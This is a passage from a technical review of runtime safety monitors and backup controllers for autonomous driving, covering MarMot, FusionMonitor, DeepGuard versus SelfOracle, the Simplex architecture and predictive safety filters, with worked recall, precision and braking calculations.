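Ensemble members that have the same fault as the driving network may agree on a wrong angle. The 2024 comparison by Grewal and colleagues did not test this, because healthy networks scored images recorded by faulty ones. Here each member had the same kind of fault as the network that drove, and recall was 53% and 33%, far below the 95% in the earlier study. The result fits this concern, although the vehicles and thresholds also differed.

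MarMot raised no false alarms in 30 normal laps on track 1 and three in 35 normal laps on track 2. It raised false alarms much more often when there were mild disturbances that the rover could handle. On track 1, it raised an alarm in 50% of the drives with harmless image changes, compared with 35% of those with harmful ones. This may be partly because the harmless drives lasted about 20 seconds, which gave MarMot more time to raise an alarm, whereas the rover left the track about 7 seconds after a harmful change began. MarMot also raised alarms in 53% of the track 1 drives in which the rover stayed on the track despite a faulty network. A higher threshold would have separated harmful from harmless networks perfectly, but an engineer would need to know that threshold in advance.

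MarMot did almost as well on faulty networks when the alarm had to come at least 4 seconds before the failure. As with ThirdEye, this may mean that MarMot identifies a bad network without predicting when it will fail.

The best alteration also depends on the controller. On recordings of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator, raising the contrast predicted 88% of the failures of faulty networks, while mirroring predicted 43%. In bad weather, SelfOracle's variational version predicted every failure, compared with 54% for mirroring. No alteration can reveal a controller that is consistently wrong. For example, a network that always steers straight ahead passes the mirror test because reversing a steering angle of 0° still gives 0°.

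### How EvoEye learns collision risk

MarMot was designed for lane keeping and has no direct information about other vehicles. A traffic monitor that only checked whether the car had detected everything around it would miss most collisions. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analysed simulated crashes by the end-to-end model DiffusionDrive and found that in 95.9% of them, the model had detected the road user it hit.

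EvoEye therefore uses data from several stages of the driving process. Its monitor, FusionMonitor, reads the messages between the modules of Baidu Apollo:

1. Perception supplies the position, heading and speed of each detected obstacle, and prediction supplies its expected path. Planning supplies the car's own intended path, and control supplies the steering, throttle and braking commands.
2. A small network for each module turns these data into a fixed-length list of numbers. Because the number of obstacles varies, the networks for perception and prediction process each obstacle separately and then combine the results, giving more weight to the important ones.
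3. Another network merges the four lists into one summary of the moment. A network with a memory for sequences then tracks how the summary changes over the last ten frames.
4. The output is a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within the next 3 seconds. A score above the threshold counts as a warning.

Cheng and colleagues trained the monitor on simulated drives, labelling a frame "unsafe" if a collision followed within 3 seconds. The monitor has only about 35,000 parameters and takes 6.3 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, well under the 50 to 100 milliseconds between Apollo's commands.

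### Highway cut-ins and unprotected intersections

The researchers tested FusionMonitor in two traffic scenarios in the CARLA simulator. In the highway scenario, six other vehicles overtook, braked suddenly or cut in just ahead of the car. In the other, five vehicles turned or crossed in front of it at an unprotected intersection. Apollo processed simulated sensor data instead of receiving the true positions of other vehicles, so the test included perception errors. The 100 highway drives produced 25 collisions, and the 177 intersection drives produced 92.

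Cheng and colleagues compared FusionMonitor with TTC, RSS and a version of SelfOracle adapted to Apollo's camera images. They set every threshold to target a false alarm rate of 5% or 1% of safe frames. Each table cell gives recall, then precision, both calculated by frame.

| Monitor | Cut-ins, 5% | Cut-ins, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 23.1%, 12.9% | 0%, 0% | 21.6%, 32.5% | 1.6%, 15.9% |
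| RSS | 31.8%, 15.9% | 10.8%, 23.5% | 26.9%, 37.0% | 10.3%, 50.5% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6%, 16.0% | 8.3%, 21.8% | 52.5%, 49.6% | 23.5%, 67.1% |
| FusionMonitor | 47.0%, 20.4% | 17.6%, 30.9% | 76.3%, 56.3% | 54.3%, 79.4% |

FusionMonitor had the highest recall and precision in every test. Precision was higher at the intersection mostly because 8.7% of frames there were unsafe, compared with 2.7% in the cut-in drives. If only 2.7% of the intersection frames had been unsafe, FusionMonitor's precision at the 5% setting would have been about 27% instead of 56%.

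The cut-in results at a 1% false-warning rate are weak. FusionMonitor missed more than four fifths of the unsafe frames, and its recall had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across three training runs. Even when only three warnings in a row were needed to count as a detection, it detected just a third of the collisions, about eight of 25. A 1% rate is also high for a car in use, because it means 36 seconds of false warnings per hour, or 72 separate alarms if each lasts half a second. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues scores models at about one false alarm per hour.

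TTC and RSS did far worse here than the braking monitor did with vehicles ahead. Before a cut-in, the distances and speeds can be similar whether or not a collision follows, and errors in Apollo's perception distort both measures. The comparison also puts RSS at a disadvantage, because Cheng and colleagues adjusted its safety margins to reach the target false alarm rates, which turned a rule for careful driving into a late collision alarm.

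SelfOracle only measures how unfamiliar an image is, yet it did well at the intersection, possibly because collisions happened mainly in the middle of the junction, where the view differs from the approach. A monitor could then score well just by recognising where the car was, much as Advani's monitors scored well by recognising turns. FusionMonitor may have benefited in the same way. Using only the control commands, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 at the intersection, although those commands contain no information about other vehicles. A baseline that used only the car's position would show how much of the performance comes from recognising location.

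The evidence for combining all four modules is mixed. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three training runs.

| Data used | Cut-ins, 5% | Cut-ins, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 26.9% | 26.6% | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| Planning and control | 19.8% | 5.1% | 52.0% | 34.2% |
| All four modules | 28.4% | 22.2% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Using only the predicted paths of other vehicles worked nearly as well as using all the inputs together at the 5% setting, and slightly better at the 1% setting. The differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

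End-to-end networks have no such messages, but a monitor can read similar information from their internal representations of traffic, the car and the road. Liang and colleagues' monitor predicted 73% of events on the network UniAD, while a monitor that checks whether recent plans are consistent predicted 57%. Their monitor also did better than the consistency check on UniAD when they fixed the thresholds beforehand, but not on DriveTransformer.

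### One warning or ten in a row

A car should probably not brake for a warning that lasts a single frame, so Cheng and colleagues also counted how many collisions each monitor detected when it had to give several warnings in a row. This requirement reversed the monitors' ranking on cut-ins at the 5% setting.

| Warnings required in a row | SelfOracle | FusionMonitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 81.3% |
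| 10 | 12.0% | 34.7% |

SelfOracle's 97.3% is much less impressive than it looks, because random warnings could score almost as well. The test data contain about 59 unsafe frames per collision, covering the 3 seconds before it. A monitor that gave warnings at random on 5% of frames would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of giving at least one in that time. It would also give at least one false warning in almost every safe drive, since these drives last for hundreds of frames.

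Ten warnings in a row take about half a second, and random flickers almost never last that long. The stricter rule therefore better tests whether a monitor has detected a continuing danger, although it leaves less time to react. Under this rule, FusionMonitor was clearly better at the intersection as well. It detected 72.1% of the collisions there, while SelfOracle detected 44.2% and neither TTC nor RSS detected more than 1.1%. On cut-ins, its advantage amounts to about nine collisions against three, out of 25.

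Detections and false alarms also need to be counted under the same rule. Cheng and colleagues count a safe drive as a false alarm if it contains even one warning, no matter how many warnings they require for a detection. This makes strict settings look worse than they are, because requiring ten warnings would also remove many false alarms.

### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

Random simulated drives may contain few of the situations that a monitor gets wrong. The second part of EvoEye, BlindSpotEvolver, therefore searches for them. It measures the monitor's average error on each drive x as

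f(x) = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − yᵢ|,

where n is the number of frames, sᵢ is the risk score for frame i, and yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe frame and 0 for a safe one. It then picks an earlier drive at random and either varies it slightly or generates a completely new one. Slight variations are more likely if nearby drives had large or uneven errors and the search has not yet covered that area well. After every ten new drives, it retrains the monitor.

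This error measure can undervalue missed collisions. In a 550-frame drive with 59 unsafe frames, a monitor that always scores 0 misses the collision but has an average error of 0.11. A monitor that always scores 0.2 on a safe drive has a larger average error, even if it never triggers an alarm.

Five rounds of searching raised recall on cut-ins from 47.0% to 53.9% at the 5% setting and from 17.6% to 22.0% at the 1% setting. Adding the same amount of randomly chosen driving data raised it to 51.2% and 21.6%, which means that much of the improvement came from having more data. At the intersection, recall rose by less than 2 percentage points at both settings.

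The search helped more with collisions that the original monitor had missed. On those cut-in drives, recall at the 5% setting rose from 25.3% to 39.8%, compared with 28.5% for random driving. The researchers had chosen these drives because the first monitor failed on them, so some improvement was likely in any case. The search's advantage over random driving is a fairer measure of its benefit.

### Whether three seconds is enough

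At the 5% setting, with three warnings required in a row, FusionMonitor's first warning came an average of 2.31 seconds before a cut-in collision and 2.48 seconds before a collision at the intersection. The other monitors gave less time. Before cut-in collisions, SelfOracle's average was 1.10 seconds and TTC's was 1.22 seconds, and at the intersection SelfOracle averaged 1.67 seconds and TTC 1.31 seconds. The table shows how hard a car warned 2.31 seconds before a collision would have to brake if the vehicle in front kept its speed.

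| Closing speed | Braking needed at once | After a 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.2 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 4.3 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 6.5 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |

The average warning would be long enough for a moderate difference in speed, but not for a stationary vehicle on a fast motorway. The 3-second horizon comes from seat-belt research, and tightening a seat belt takes far less time than stopping a car. Cheng and colleagues warn that this horizon does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

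The averages also include only the collisions that each monitor detected. At the 1% setting, FusionMonitor's average was 2.03 seconds for cut-ins, but it detected only a third of those collisions. Counting the missed collisions as zero seconds reduces the average to about 0.7 seconds. At the intersection, the same calculation gives 1.7 seconds.

The fixed horizon can also count useful warnings as errors. In one cut-in example from Cheng and colleagues, the retrained monitor raised an alarm about 4 seconds before the collision. The training labels still classed that moment as safe, so the first second of a correct and unusually early alarm counted as a false positive.

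*Dual Stress* (2026) compares two kinds of alarm for a planner that optimises its path under safety constraints, one based on distances and the other on a "stress" signal. An alarm counts as timely if the vehicle can still brake to avoid the collision. In 78 of the 309 collisions that braking could have prevented, neither kind of alarm was timely. All 78 did trigger an alarm, but typically 0.05 seconds too late.

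### Learning only from simulated collisions

FusionMonitor learned from 143 simulated collisions, 33 in cut-ins and 110 at the intersection. The test drives used the same two kinds of situation with different speeds, positions and timings. The results therefore show that the monitor can handle new versions of familiar situations, but not that it would detect a different danger, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. TTC and RSS need no examples of collisions, which is an advantage in situations that nobody has simulated.

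Cheng and colleagues note that real sensors, vehicles and traffic differ from simulated ones, and that the monitor still needs testing on real driving and with systems other than Apollo. A monitor trained on one version of Apollo may also become unreliable after an update, even if it works well on the road at first. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar problem with simulators, which may predict the accident rate correctly for one driving system and wrongly for another, because a new system may confuse human drivers in ways that the simulator does not reproduce.

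Monitors can be trained on real driving without crashes, but only if failure means something other than a collision. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a monitor on recordings of human drivers and defined failure by how far the driving model's output differed from what the human did. Such a monitor predicts where the model is likely to drive differently from a person, so it can count braking earlier than the human as a failure even when that is safe. Its training data also has no examples of the last seconds before a collision.

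## Whether acting before misbehaviour beats healing after it

Most of the monitors above only raise alarms, with the response left to future work. *DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) combines an image monitor much like SelfOracle's with automatic warnings, slowing and braking, and was tested in the same simulator as SelfOracle. The paper argues that DeepGuard is safer because it acts before the car misbehaves, while SelfOracle heals the car afterwards. This argument misdescribes SelfOracle and does not establish how much acting early helps.

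### How DeepGuard chooses a response

Like SelfOracle, DeepGuard tracks the smoothed reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on sunny driving. A larger error brings a stronger response.

| Reconstruction error | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | None | The controller drives as usual |
| 0.05 to 0.055 | 1 | Let the anomaly pass |
| 0.055 to 0.059 | 1 | Warn the human driver that the car may be leaving its lane |
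| 0.059 to 0.069 | 2 | Also reduce speed |
| 0.069 or more | 3 | Brake to a stop, then hand control to the human driver |

Hussain and colleagues call the mildest response "self-healing", although DeepGuard does nothing at that stage. The controller keeps driving, and the car carries on normally if the unusual conditions last only a moment. At level 3, the driver takes over once the car has stopped, so that the controller can't set off again in the same fog or snow.

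The researchers set the limits from what they saw in the simulator. Above 0.05 the car began to lose the lane centre, and most collisions happened above 0.069. These limits may not suit another autoencoder or road. On the gamma curve that the SelfOracle study fitted to one of its autoencoders, about 12% of frames in normal driving would exceed 0.05, 3% would exceed 0.059 and 0.5% would exceed 0.069. DeepGuard's rates may differ because its autoencoders have different errors and smoothing removes brief peaks. Still, at 12 frames per second, 0.5% is an average of one frame every 17 seconds, and each would call for an emergency stop.

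The paper also uses 0.05 both as the error at which responses begin and as the accepted false alarm rate from which DeepGuard calculates its alarm threshold. The calculated threshold need not equal 0.05. If it were 0.045, an error of 0.047 would count as an anomaly but fall below every band in the table. The published algorithm assigns such cases to level 3, so the mildest anomalies would trigger the emergency brake. This is probably a slip in the printed version, but anyone who reuses the algorithm should correct it.

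### The argument and its key word

The case for DeepGuard over SelfOracle has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once a car misbehaves, its safety is already lost, and healing is useless.
2. SelfOracle heals the car only after it has misbehaved.
3. DeepGuard acts before the car misbehaves.
4. DeepGuard is therefore safer.

The answer depends largely on what counts as misbehaviour. Hussain and colleagues use "inconsistent behaviour" to mean that the car either fails to follow the centre of its lane or collides. A car half a metre off centre and one that has hit a barrier both meet this definition, though their situations are very different.

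| Claim | If misbehaviour means a crash | If it includes leaving the lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is already lost | Mostly true | Often false, since the car can steer back |
| SelfOracle heals only afterwards | False | False, since healing would start at the alarm, before or after the drift |
| DeepGuard acts beforehand | True when the alarm comes in time | Often false |

The argument fails on either reading. It looks convincing because the claim about lost safety makes readers think of crashes, but the system mainly responds to drifting.

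### What SelfOracle's healing period is

In SelfOracle's labelled recordings, a "healing period" follows each crash, after the simulator has put the car back on the road. Stocco and Calzana leave this period out of the scoring, and no healing system runs during it. Hussain and colleagues took it to be the time when a healing system works, which is an understandable misreading given the name.

SelfOracle is designed to start self-healing much earlier, when the smoothed reconstruction error exceeds the threshold, and bring the car to a safe state. The healing system would use the time between the scored window and the crash to "execute countermeasures against the predicted future misbehavior", as Stocco and Calzana put it.

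Two other publications from the same group confirm this reading. *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020), a short summary of the work, describes the aim as detecting a change early enough for "preventive countermeasures". *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) describes a monitor that warns the main driving system to take countermeasures, such as returning to a safe state.

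SelfOracle's developers left all of these countermeasures to future work, so there are no results from a SelfOracle healing system, early or late, to compare with DeepGuard's.

The reaction period, about 4 seconds before each crash, is a gap that SelfOracle's developers left when they labelled the footage. The monitor checks every image and can raise an alarm at any moment. Hussain and colleagues also misread this period as a fixed delay in which SelfOracle cannot respond to a new anomaly, and they blame it for SelfOracle's recall of 77% and for "more crashes".

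The gap could still lower SelfOracle's recall in another way, because SelfOracle's scoring counts a failure as missed if the only alarm comes in the last 4 seconds before it. If DeepGuard's scoring counts such alarms as correct, it is more lenient than SelfOracle's.

### When safety is actually lost

Healing cannot undo a serious crash, but a car that has drifted can still recover. DeepGuard's lane warning depends on this, because Hussain and colleagues assume that the car has already left the lane centre when the warning sounds, and they expect the driver to bring it back. They describe the emergency brake as a response for a car that still misbehaves after the milder measures. Level 3 begins at an error of 0.069, where they also saw the car stop following the centre of the road. DeepGuard's strongest response may therefore start after misbehaviour, as recovery does. A stalled car can also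 often drive on, provided that nothing hits it first.

A better dividing line is whether the car can still return to a state its controller can handle. Guan and Li (2026) make this precise in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*. A given controller will stay safe indefinitely from some combinations of position, speed and surrounding traffic, but will eventually crash from others, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Some of these dangerous states are recoverable, meaning that different actions would safely return the car to a state where the original controller can take over again.

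Guan and Li score recoverability as

G = β^τ if the car gets back after τ steps without an unsafe event, and 0 otherwise,

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.95, a return in 10 steps scores 0.60 and a return in 40 steps scores 0.13. Training looks for the corrections with the highest scores, which are those that return the car fastest. During driving, one network estimates whether the original controller would stay safe and another estimates G. Corrections begin when the safety estimate falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and they stop when the safety estimate rises above 0.9. The mathematical guarantee of safety assumes perfectly predictable motion and exact values, whereas the networks supply only estimates.

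None of these conditions refers to the lane centre. A car may be in no danger when it wanders on an empty road, and it may already be too close to a lorry to stop even when it is perfectly centred.

Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator that uses recorded urban traffic. The original controller collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. With corrections, 117 of those became safe, but 13 of the 1,464 safe scenarios became unsafe. The number of unsafe scenarios therefore fell from 244 to 140, a reduction of 43%. The paper's summary gives 48%, which leaves out the 13 new failures. The corrections were active in about 202 of the 244 dangerous scenarios, and roughly four in ten of those 202 remained unsafe.

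*RoG-DAgger* (2026) isolates the effect of timing in a test where an expert planner takes over from a driving network. The planner steps in when it predicts a collision and can still find a way to avoid it. At the normal takeover time, 11.1% of takeovers ended in a collision with the road user that had triggered them. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the figure to 28.0%, while taking over up to 0.3 seconds early brought no clear improvement.

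This supports acting before the last useful moment, but not acting as early as possible. The shifts were small, so the test can't show the effect of several extra seconds. Accumulated errors can also push a car into states from which the same controller struggles to recover, which *AutoAgent0* (2026) gives as its motivation for acting before errors build up. But when a monitor acts very early, more of the cars it slows or stops would have been fine without it.

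### How many failures DeepGuard prevented

Hussain and colleagues tested DeepGuard with the three controllers used for SelfOracle. Their best monitor, a variational autoencoder, predicted 80% to 93% of failures. Averaged over three kinds of autoencoder, the responses prevented 87% to 89% of the failures that DeepGuard had predicted. This is easy to mistake for the share of all failures prevented, which is a product:

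overall prevention = share of failures predicted × share of those prevented.

The table applies this to the variational autoencoder, using its own prevention rates instead of the averages.

| Controller | Failures predicted | Predicted failures prevented | All failures prevented | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 93% | 91% | 85% | 26% |
| DAVE-2 | 83% | 88% | 73% | 37% |
| Epoch | 80% | 89% | 71% | 40% |

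More failures went unprevented because the monitor missed them than because the response failed. The test contained 607 scored failures, and the monitor missed 96 of them. If the prevention rates apply to the other 511, the responses failed in about 56 cases. The deep autoencoder, a weaker monitor, shows the same pattern. Its responses prevented 86% or 87% of predicted failures, almost the same share as with the variational autoencoder. But it predicted only 60% to 71% of failures, so only 52% to 62% were prevented overall.

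Acting early also means responding to false alarms, which lower the figures in the precision column. Across the three controllers, the variational autoencoder raised 963 false alarms and prevented about 455 failures, or about two false alarms for each failure prevented. How much this matters depends on the response each alarm triggers. A false alarm at the bottom of level 1 changes nothing, whereas one at level 3 stops the car in the road and hands it to a driver. Hussain and colleagues do not break the alarms down by level.

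They also do not report how far the cars got, so the loss of availability is unknown. This matters because a system can prevent nearly every failure by stopping the car often enough.

A larger problem is that the study reports no matching drives with the responses switched off. If DeepGuard lets a brief anomaly pass and the car stays on the road, it might have stayed there without the response. The 85%, 73% and 71% are therefore best read as upper estimates for this simulator.

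### When a response does more harm than good

Some responses cause failures, as the 13 newly unsafe scenarios in Guan and Li's test show. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, a study of AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, gives a simple way to account for this. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) defines p as the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, r as the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d as the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. The net gain is

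pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d).

Guan and Li's results can be put into this formula, with scenarios in place of tasks.

| Method | Rescued (r) | Spoiled (d) | Worthwhile if more than this share would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections only in recoverable states | 48.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Retraining the whole controller | 45.5% | 40.5% | 47% |

Retraining the whole controller on the same dangerous scenarios prevented almost as many failures as the targeted corrections did, but it caused failures in two in five of the drives that would have been safe. In the test set, 14% of scenarios would have failed without intervention, so the targeted corrections were clearly worthwhile and the retraining was not. On ordinary roads, far fewer than 1.8% of such short scenarios would end in failure, so even the targeted corrections would cause more failures than they prevented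 if their effects on safe and unsafe drives stayed the same. They would probably make a smaller share of safe drives fail in ordinary traffic, because the test set consisted of rare and hazardous scenarios, but a manufacturer would have to measure this.

The study of AI agents recommends a trial of 50 to 100 tasks with the intervention on and off, which is far too few for a car. If an intervention spoiled one safe drive in 1,000, a trial of 100 safe drives would have a 90% chance of showing no harm.

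### Comparing the two monitors fairly

Hussain and colleagues compare DeepGuard's recall of 93% with SelfOracle's 77%. The 93% is for Chauffeur, the controller on which DeepGuard did best, while the 77% covers all three controllers. SelfOracle's recall on Chauffeur was 81%. The next table compares the variational autoencoders on the same basis.

| Controller | SelfOracle recall | DeepGuard recall | SelfOracle precision | DeepGuard precision |
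|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 81% | 93% | 20% | 26% |
| DAVE-2 | 76% | 83% | 33% | 37% |
| Epoch | 76% | 80% | 32% | 40% |
| All three | 77% | 84% | 28% | 35% |

DeepGuard still leads throughout, but by 7 percentage points overall instead of 16. Even this comparison is not controlled, because Hussain and colleagues copied SelfOracle's results from its paper, down to the individual counts, instead of running SelfOracle on their own drives. They retrained the controllers on 120,624 images and tested on 650,866, whereas the SelfOracle study used 124,638 and 778,592. Both monitors use the same kind of autoencoder, the same method for setting the threshold and the same accepted false alarm rate, so the gap is at least as likely to come from differences in the drives as from differences in the monitors.

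In later tests, the choice of track and the choice of scoring method each changed SelfOracle's recall by more than DeepGuard's advantage. When Stocco and Tonella ran SelfOracle's original autoencoder in rain, its recall 3 seconds before a failure was 100% on the lake track, 61% on the mountain track and 36% on the jungle track. In the ThirdEye study by Stocco and colleagues, SelfOracle's average recall was 61% when they used the mean error in each one-second window and 86% when they used the highest.

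Percentages copied without their counts can mislead even the people who produced them. The short summary of SelfOracle gives the 77% as 589 of 765 failures, but the full study scored only 526 failures, of which the monitor predicted 405.

### Trigger, timing and action

"Early" and "late" describe only when a response starts, not what triggers it or what it does. The same system can be early in one drive and late in another. In one of the drives with a faulty network, SelfOracle's image error rose only after the car had left the road. DeepGuard relies on the same kind of error, so it would also have acted too late there, even though its developers class it as a system that acts before misbehaviour.

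| System | What triggers a response | When it starts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | An unfamiliar image | At the alarm, by design | Not built |
| DeepGuard | The size of the image error | At the alarm, sometimes after the car has drifted | Waits, warns, slows, or brakes and hands over |
| Guan and Li | An estimate that the controller will fail but the car can recover | Before a collision, whether or not the car has drifted | Adjusts the planned path |
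| *RoG-DAgger* | A predicted collision that a planner can still avoid | Shortly before the collision | Lets the planner take over |

One of Guan and Li's scenarios shows why the choice of action matters. A vehicle from the side moved into the car's path as the car approached a red light. The original controller slowed down, then braked harder, and the vehicles collided at 14.1 seconds. The corrections instead sped the car up in three short bursts, starting at 9.0, 11.4 and 12.9 seconds, and it avoided the collision. A system that always slows down after an alarm would probably have failed here, however early the alarm came. Still, speeding up towards a red light would be a bad general rule. The other vehicle also followed its recorded path and could not react to the car.

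The early start was not enough on its own either. The car crashed when the researchers removed the burst at 9.0 seconds, and also when they kept that burst but removed the one at 11.4 seconds. Without the burst at 12.9 seconds, it still avoided a crash, but the smallest gap shrank from 0.53 m to 0.45 m.

Research on robots also distinguishes the alarm from the action that follows it. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for robot-control models by the outcomes that followed their alarms. With the same monitor, a different action could improve the outcome, but in the two main tests with capable robot models, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. In five of the eight combinations of monitor and action, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test data. In a highway simulation with deliberately faulty high-level commands, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous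 Driving* (2026) found that success depended on detecting the problem early and having an effective fallback.

A car can also combine early action with recovery. Suppose early action prevents 71% of failures, as DeepGuard's figures suggest for Epoch, and a separate recovery mechanism saves half of the cars that still begin to misbehave. Together they would prevent 71% + 0.5 × 29%, or about 86%, of failures. The gain would be smaller if the same conditions made both fail, for example if both relied on a camera covered by snow.

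To measure the benefit of acting early, researchers would need to keep the controller, drives, monitor and braking response the same and vary only when braking starts. The car would brake at the alarm in one set of runs and when it first left its lane in another. A third set without the braking response would show how often the car needed help.

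## Backup controllers and command filters

An alarm is only useful if the car then responds safely. Some mechanisms therefore combine monitoring and intervention by checking every command before the car carries it out and replacing the unsafe ones. They calculate whether the car could still reach a safe state, usually a stop, after carrying out the command, rather than estimating how likely the controller is to fail.

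### The Simplex architecture

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to try out new control software on safety-critical machines without trusting it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, normally drives. A simpler, trusted controller can stop the machine or keep it stable. A monitor checks the machine's state at every step and switches to the trusted controller when continuing would be unsafe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

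*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the trusted controller only has to be simple enough for engineers to verify that it keeps or restores safety. It doesn't need to drive well, so it can be a program that brakes in a straight line, which is far easier to verify than a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

The switching rule is the hardest part to design, because the switch must happen while the trusted controller can still save the car. Engineers can find this boundary in several ways:

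- For a simple machine, they can calculate the set of states from which the trusted controller always returns to stability.
- Reachability analysis calculates every state that the machine could reach in the next few moments and checks whether any is unsafe. It suits more kinds of machine but needs much more computation.
- A safety envelope sets fixed limits, for example on speed and on the distance to obstacles. The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could serve as such a limit.

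Nesti and colleagues calculated stable states for a motorised pendulum that must balance upright, and used a safety envelope for a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. In both systems, the backup handled unsafe behaviour by the neural controller. They also ran the neural controller and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that a crash, delay or cyberattack in the controller's software could not disable the backup.

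The system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If the network regained control as soon as the car was barely safe, it might accelerate and trigger the backup again. One remedy is to return control only once the car is well inside the safe region. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control for good. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) instead return control to the network and retrain it after it issues unsafe commands. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup's commands while the system runs, so engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance and can even use a second neural network as the backup. In their simulations, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

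### The predictive safety filter

Simplex replaces the whole controller, even when a small correction would be enough. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, changes the command as little as possible. At every step, it searches for a backup plan of N commands, u₀ to u_N−1, that begins as close as possible to the command u_L from the learned controller:

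minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖

subject to:

- x₀ = the current state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), where f is a model of how the car moves
- every state xᵢ is allowed (for example, it involves no collision)
- every command uᵢ is possible (for example, the brakes can deliver it)
- the last state, x_N, lies in a set of states known to be safe, such as standing still off the path of traffic

If the learned command can start such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged (u₀ = u_L). Otherwise, the car carries out the nearest command that can. The car executes only the first command of each plan before the filter makes a new one. The original version also keeps the plan within states where the model is known to be accurate.

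When the filter finds no new full-length plan, the car can follow the rest of the previous plan, which still leads to a safe state. The filter can therefore guarantee safety beyond the next few seconds, provided that the model is right and a plan existed at the start.

To allow for errors in the model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits progressively along the plan. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. It succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, without breaking a limit, whereas the same learning method without the filter did break them. The filter intervened less as the model improved. With their settings, the limits were 38% tighter at the end of the 20-step plan than at the start, so the margin for error can make a filter quite cautious.

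### The last safe moment at 20 m/s

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 6 m/s², and the filter checks a command every 0.1 seconds. The car needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop, and it travels another 2 m between checks if it holds its speed. The filter can therefore accept a command to keep the same speed only if the obstacle is at least 35.3 m away, or about 1.8 seconds from impact.

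If the gap is 36 m, keeping the speed leaves 34 m, which is still enough, so the filter does nothing. At 34 m, keeping the speed would leave only 32 m, which is too little, so the filter makes the smallest sufficient change and brakes at about 4 m/s² for that step. After that, the car has no margin left and must brake at the full 6 m/s² until it stops.

The gap at which the filter must intervene depends on the command. If the network outputs an acceleration command of 2 m/s², the filter must reject it at any gap below 36.0 m, because the car would end the step with a smaller gap and a higher speed.

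The extra 2 m for the time step is essential. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) studies filters that act when the vehicle reaches the boundary of the states from which a crash is unavoidable. In theory that is early enough, but a vehicle that updates its commands at intervals can cross the boundary between two updates. Engineers often add a margin by trial and error. Borquez instead calculates every state from which the vehicle could reach the boundary within one step, assuming the worst possible command. In a simulation with a 0.2-second step, a small robot hit an obstacle when its filter used the ordinary boundary and avoided it when the filter used the expanded one.

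### What a wet road or a perception error does

The guarantee holds only if the filter's figures for braking, distance and speed are right. The table shows what happens if the car starts full braking when the filter calculates that the obstacle is 35.3 m away, or as soon as it detects the obstacle if that is later.

| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All the figures are right | The car stops 2 m short |
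| The road is wet, and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² | It hits the obstacle at 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |
| The obstacle is 5 m closer than estimated | It hits the obstacle at 6 m/s (22 km/h) |
| The car detects the obstacle only at 20 m | It hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s (46 km/h) |
| The car never detects the obstacle | The filter does not act, and the impact is at 20 m/s (72 km/h) |

Engineers could assume wet-road braking at all times, but the filter would then act at 52 m instead of 35 m. On a dry road, it would often override a controller that was about to brake by itself.

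Small model errors can also leave the filter without a valid plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) therefore add a second optimisation problem, which always has a solution because it may break the limits slightly. Its commands steer the system back to states where the original filter works. This helps when the car is just outside its safe region, but it cannot shorten the stopping distance on ice.

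### Safe but stuck

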